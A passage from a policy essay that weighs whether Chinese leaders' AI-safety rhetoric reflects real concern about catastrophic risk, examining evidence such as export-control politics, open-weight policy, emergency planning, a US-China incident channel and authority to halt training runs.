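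This may not be the clear failure of the test that it appears to be, because Amodei had also called for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that official attacks overwhelmingly concerned how he and others talked about China and hardly addressed the slowdown itself. Chinese specialists mostly doubted his motives or thought the plan impractical, neither of which amounts to rejecting the idea. In conversations, some influential members of the AI policy community expressed growing concern about the most advanced models and an interest in slowing down.

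When Xi visited Washington later that month, neither government agreed to slow anything. Before the talks, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. A leader might fear runaway AI and still refuse to slow down alone because he fears a rival's lead more. But China's own targets discourage caution. Lee reports that the adoption target rises from 70 per cent in 2027 to 90 per cent by 2030, and an official who delays adoption for safety may miss it.

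*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that Chinese AI policy has moved back and forth between control and growth since 2017, depending on how leaders saw the economy and China's technological position. A precaution that survived a weak economy would therefore be more convincing evidence of concern about rare disasters than one introduced when leaders were confident.

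Open-weight models would make a fairer test than Amodei's proposal, because China would lose influence and customers by restricting them. In Shanghai, Xi instead repeated his support for open-source AI. Arcesati mentioned media reports that some restrictions might be coming, but leaders might impose them to keep technology from leaking abroad. To judge the motive, outsiders would have to see whether the rules depended on a model's dangerous abilities or on its commercial value.

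China's national emergency plan includes AI incidents, but writing a plan takes little effort. A government that expected to need it would run exercises in which officials had to trace copies of a dangerous model, contact the companies hosting them and shut the copies down. Surprise exercises would be better evidence of that expectation than staged ones.

The Washington summit produced one part of such a response. The White House announced a communication channel for incidents involving superintelligence and a dialogue due to meet by November. The channel will be useful only if both sides agree on what counts as an incident and their staff practise using it.

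Zhang Jun's "stop button" needs someone with the authority to press it. Under the guidelines on AI agents, developers should be able to block an agent's improper behaviour, which covers part of the problem. If the government gave a named official the power to stop a company's training run before the model reached the public, that would be much stronger evidence that bottom-line language reflects reasoning about rare disasters.

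The official would also need protection when an alarm proved false. Otherwise he would risk his career by halting a valuable model, since he could seldom prove that he had prevented a disaster. Xi's rule for typhoons, which accepts nine unnecessary precautions out of ten, would protect him if leaders applied it to AI. Lee thinks the people in China who worry most about frontier risks currently have far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies.

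### When a ritual phrase protects people who are worried

Some people in the system may be worried about AI while others only repeat the bottom-line language, and that language may help the worried ones. The leadership therefore may not be simply either concerned or going through a ritual, as assumed so far.

For example, an expert committee of the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan, wrote the principle "always under human control" into its ethical norms in 2021, two years before Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative adopted almost the same words. Once it was the leader's phrase, any official could quote it safely. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three leading researchers, argues more broadly that experts help shape Chinese policy, so it does not all come from Xi.

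A regulator who wants money to test whether models can deceive their operators can now present the request as carrying out Xi's instruction. Colleagues who would rather spend it on computing centres can question the cost, but they cannot easily call the goal mistaken. This works even if those colleagues repeat the phrase without believing it. Dong's article similarly cited Xi's words on human control while discussing why safety pledges need verification.

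The same phrase also protects people with other aims. Chen Yixin's ministry can invoke human control to justify more censorship, and an industry official can use it to demand Chinese chips. Since the phrase doesn't rank these dangers, the most powerful agency may decide which ones get funding. Colville warns that although some Chinese scientists may sincerely want safe AI, foreigners cannot assume that the government shares those scientists' priorities or that they can push against it.

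This possibility makes a costly precaution weaker evidence that the leaders themselves are concerned. In the example, the observer gave such a precaution only a 10 per cent chance if the leaders' language was ritual. That chance might rise to 30 per cent if worried experts can use the language to get precautions approved. Seeing the precaution would then raise the probability that the leaders are concerned from 30 to 42 per cent, instead of to 68 per cent. The precaution would protect the public just as well, but it would be easier to reverse, because the experts could no longer defend it by citing Xi if he stopped using the phrase.
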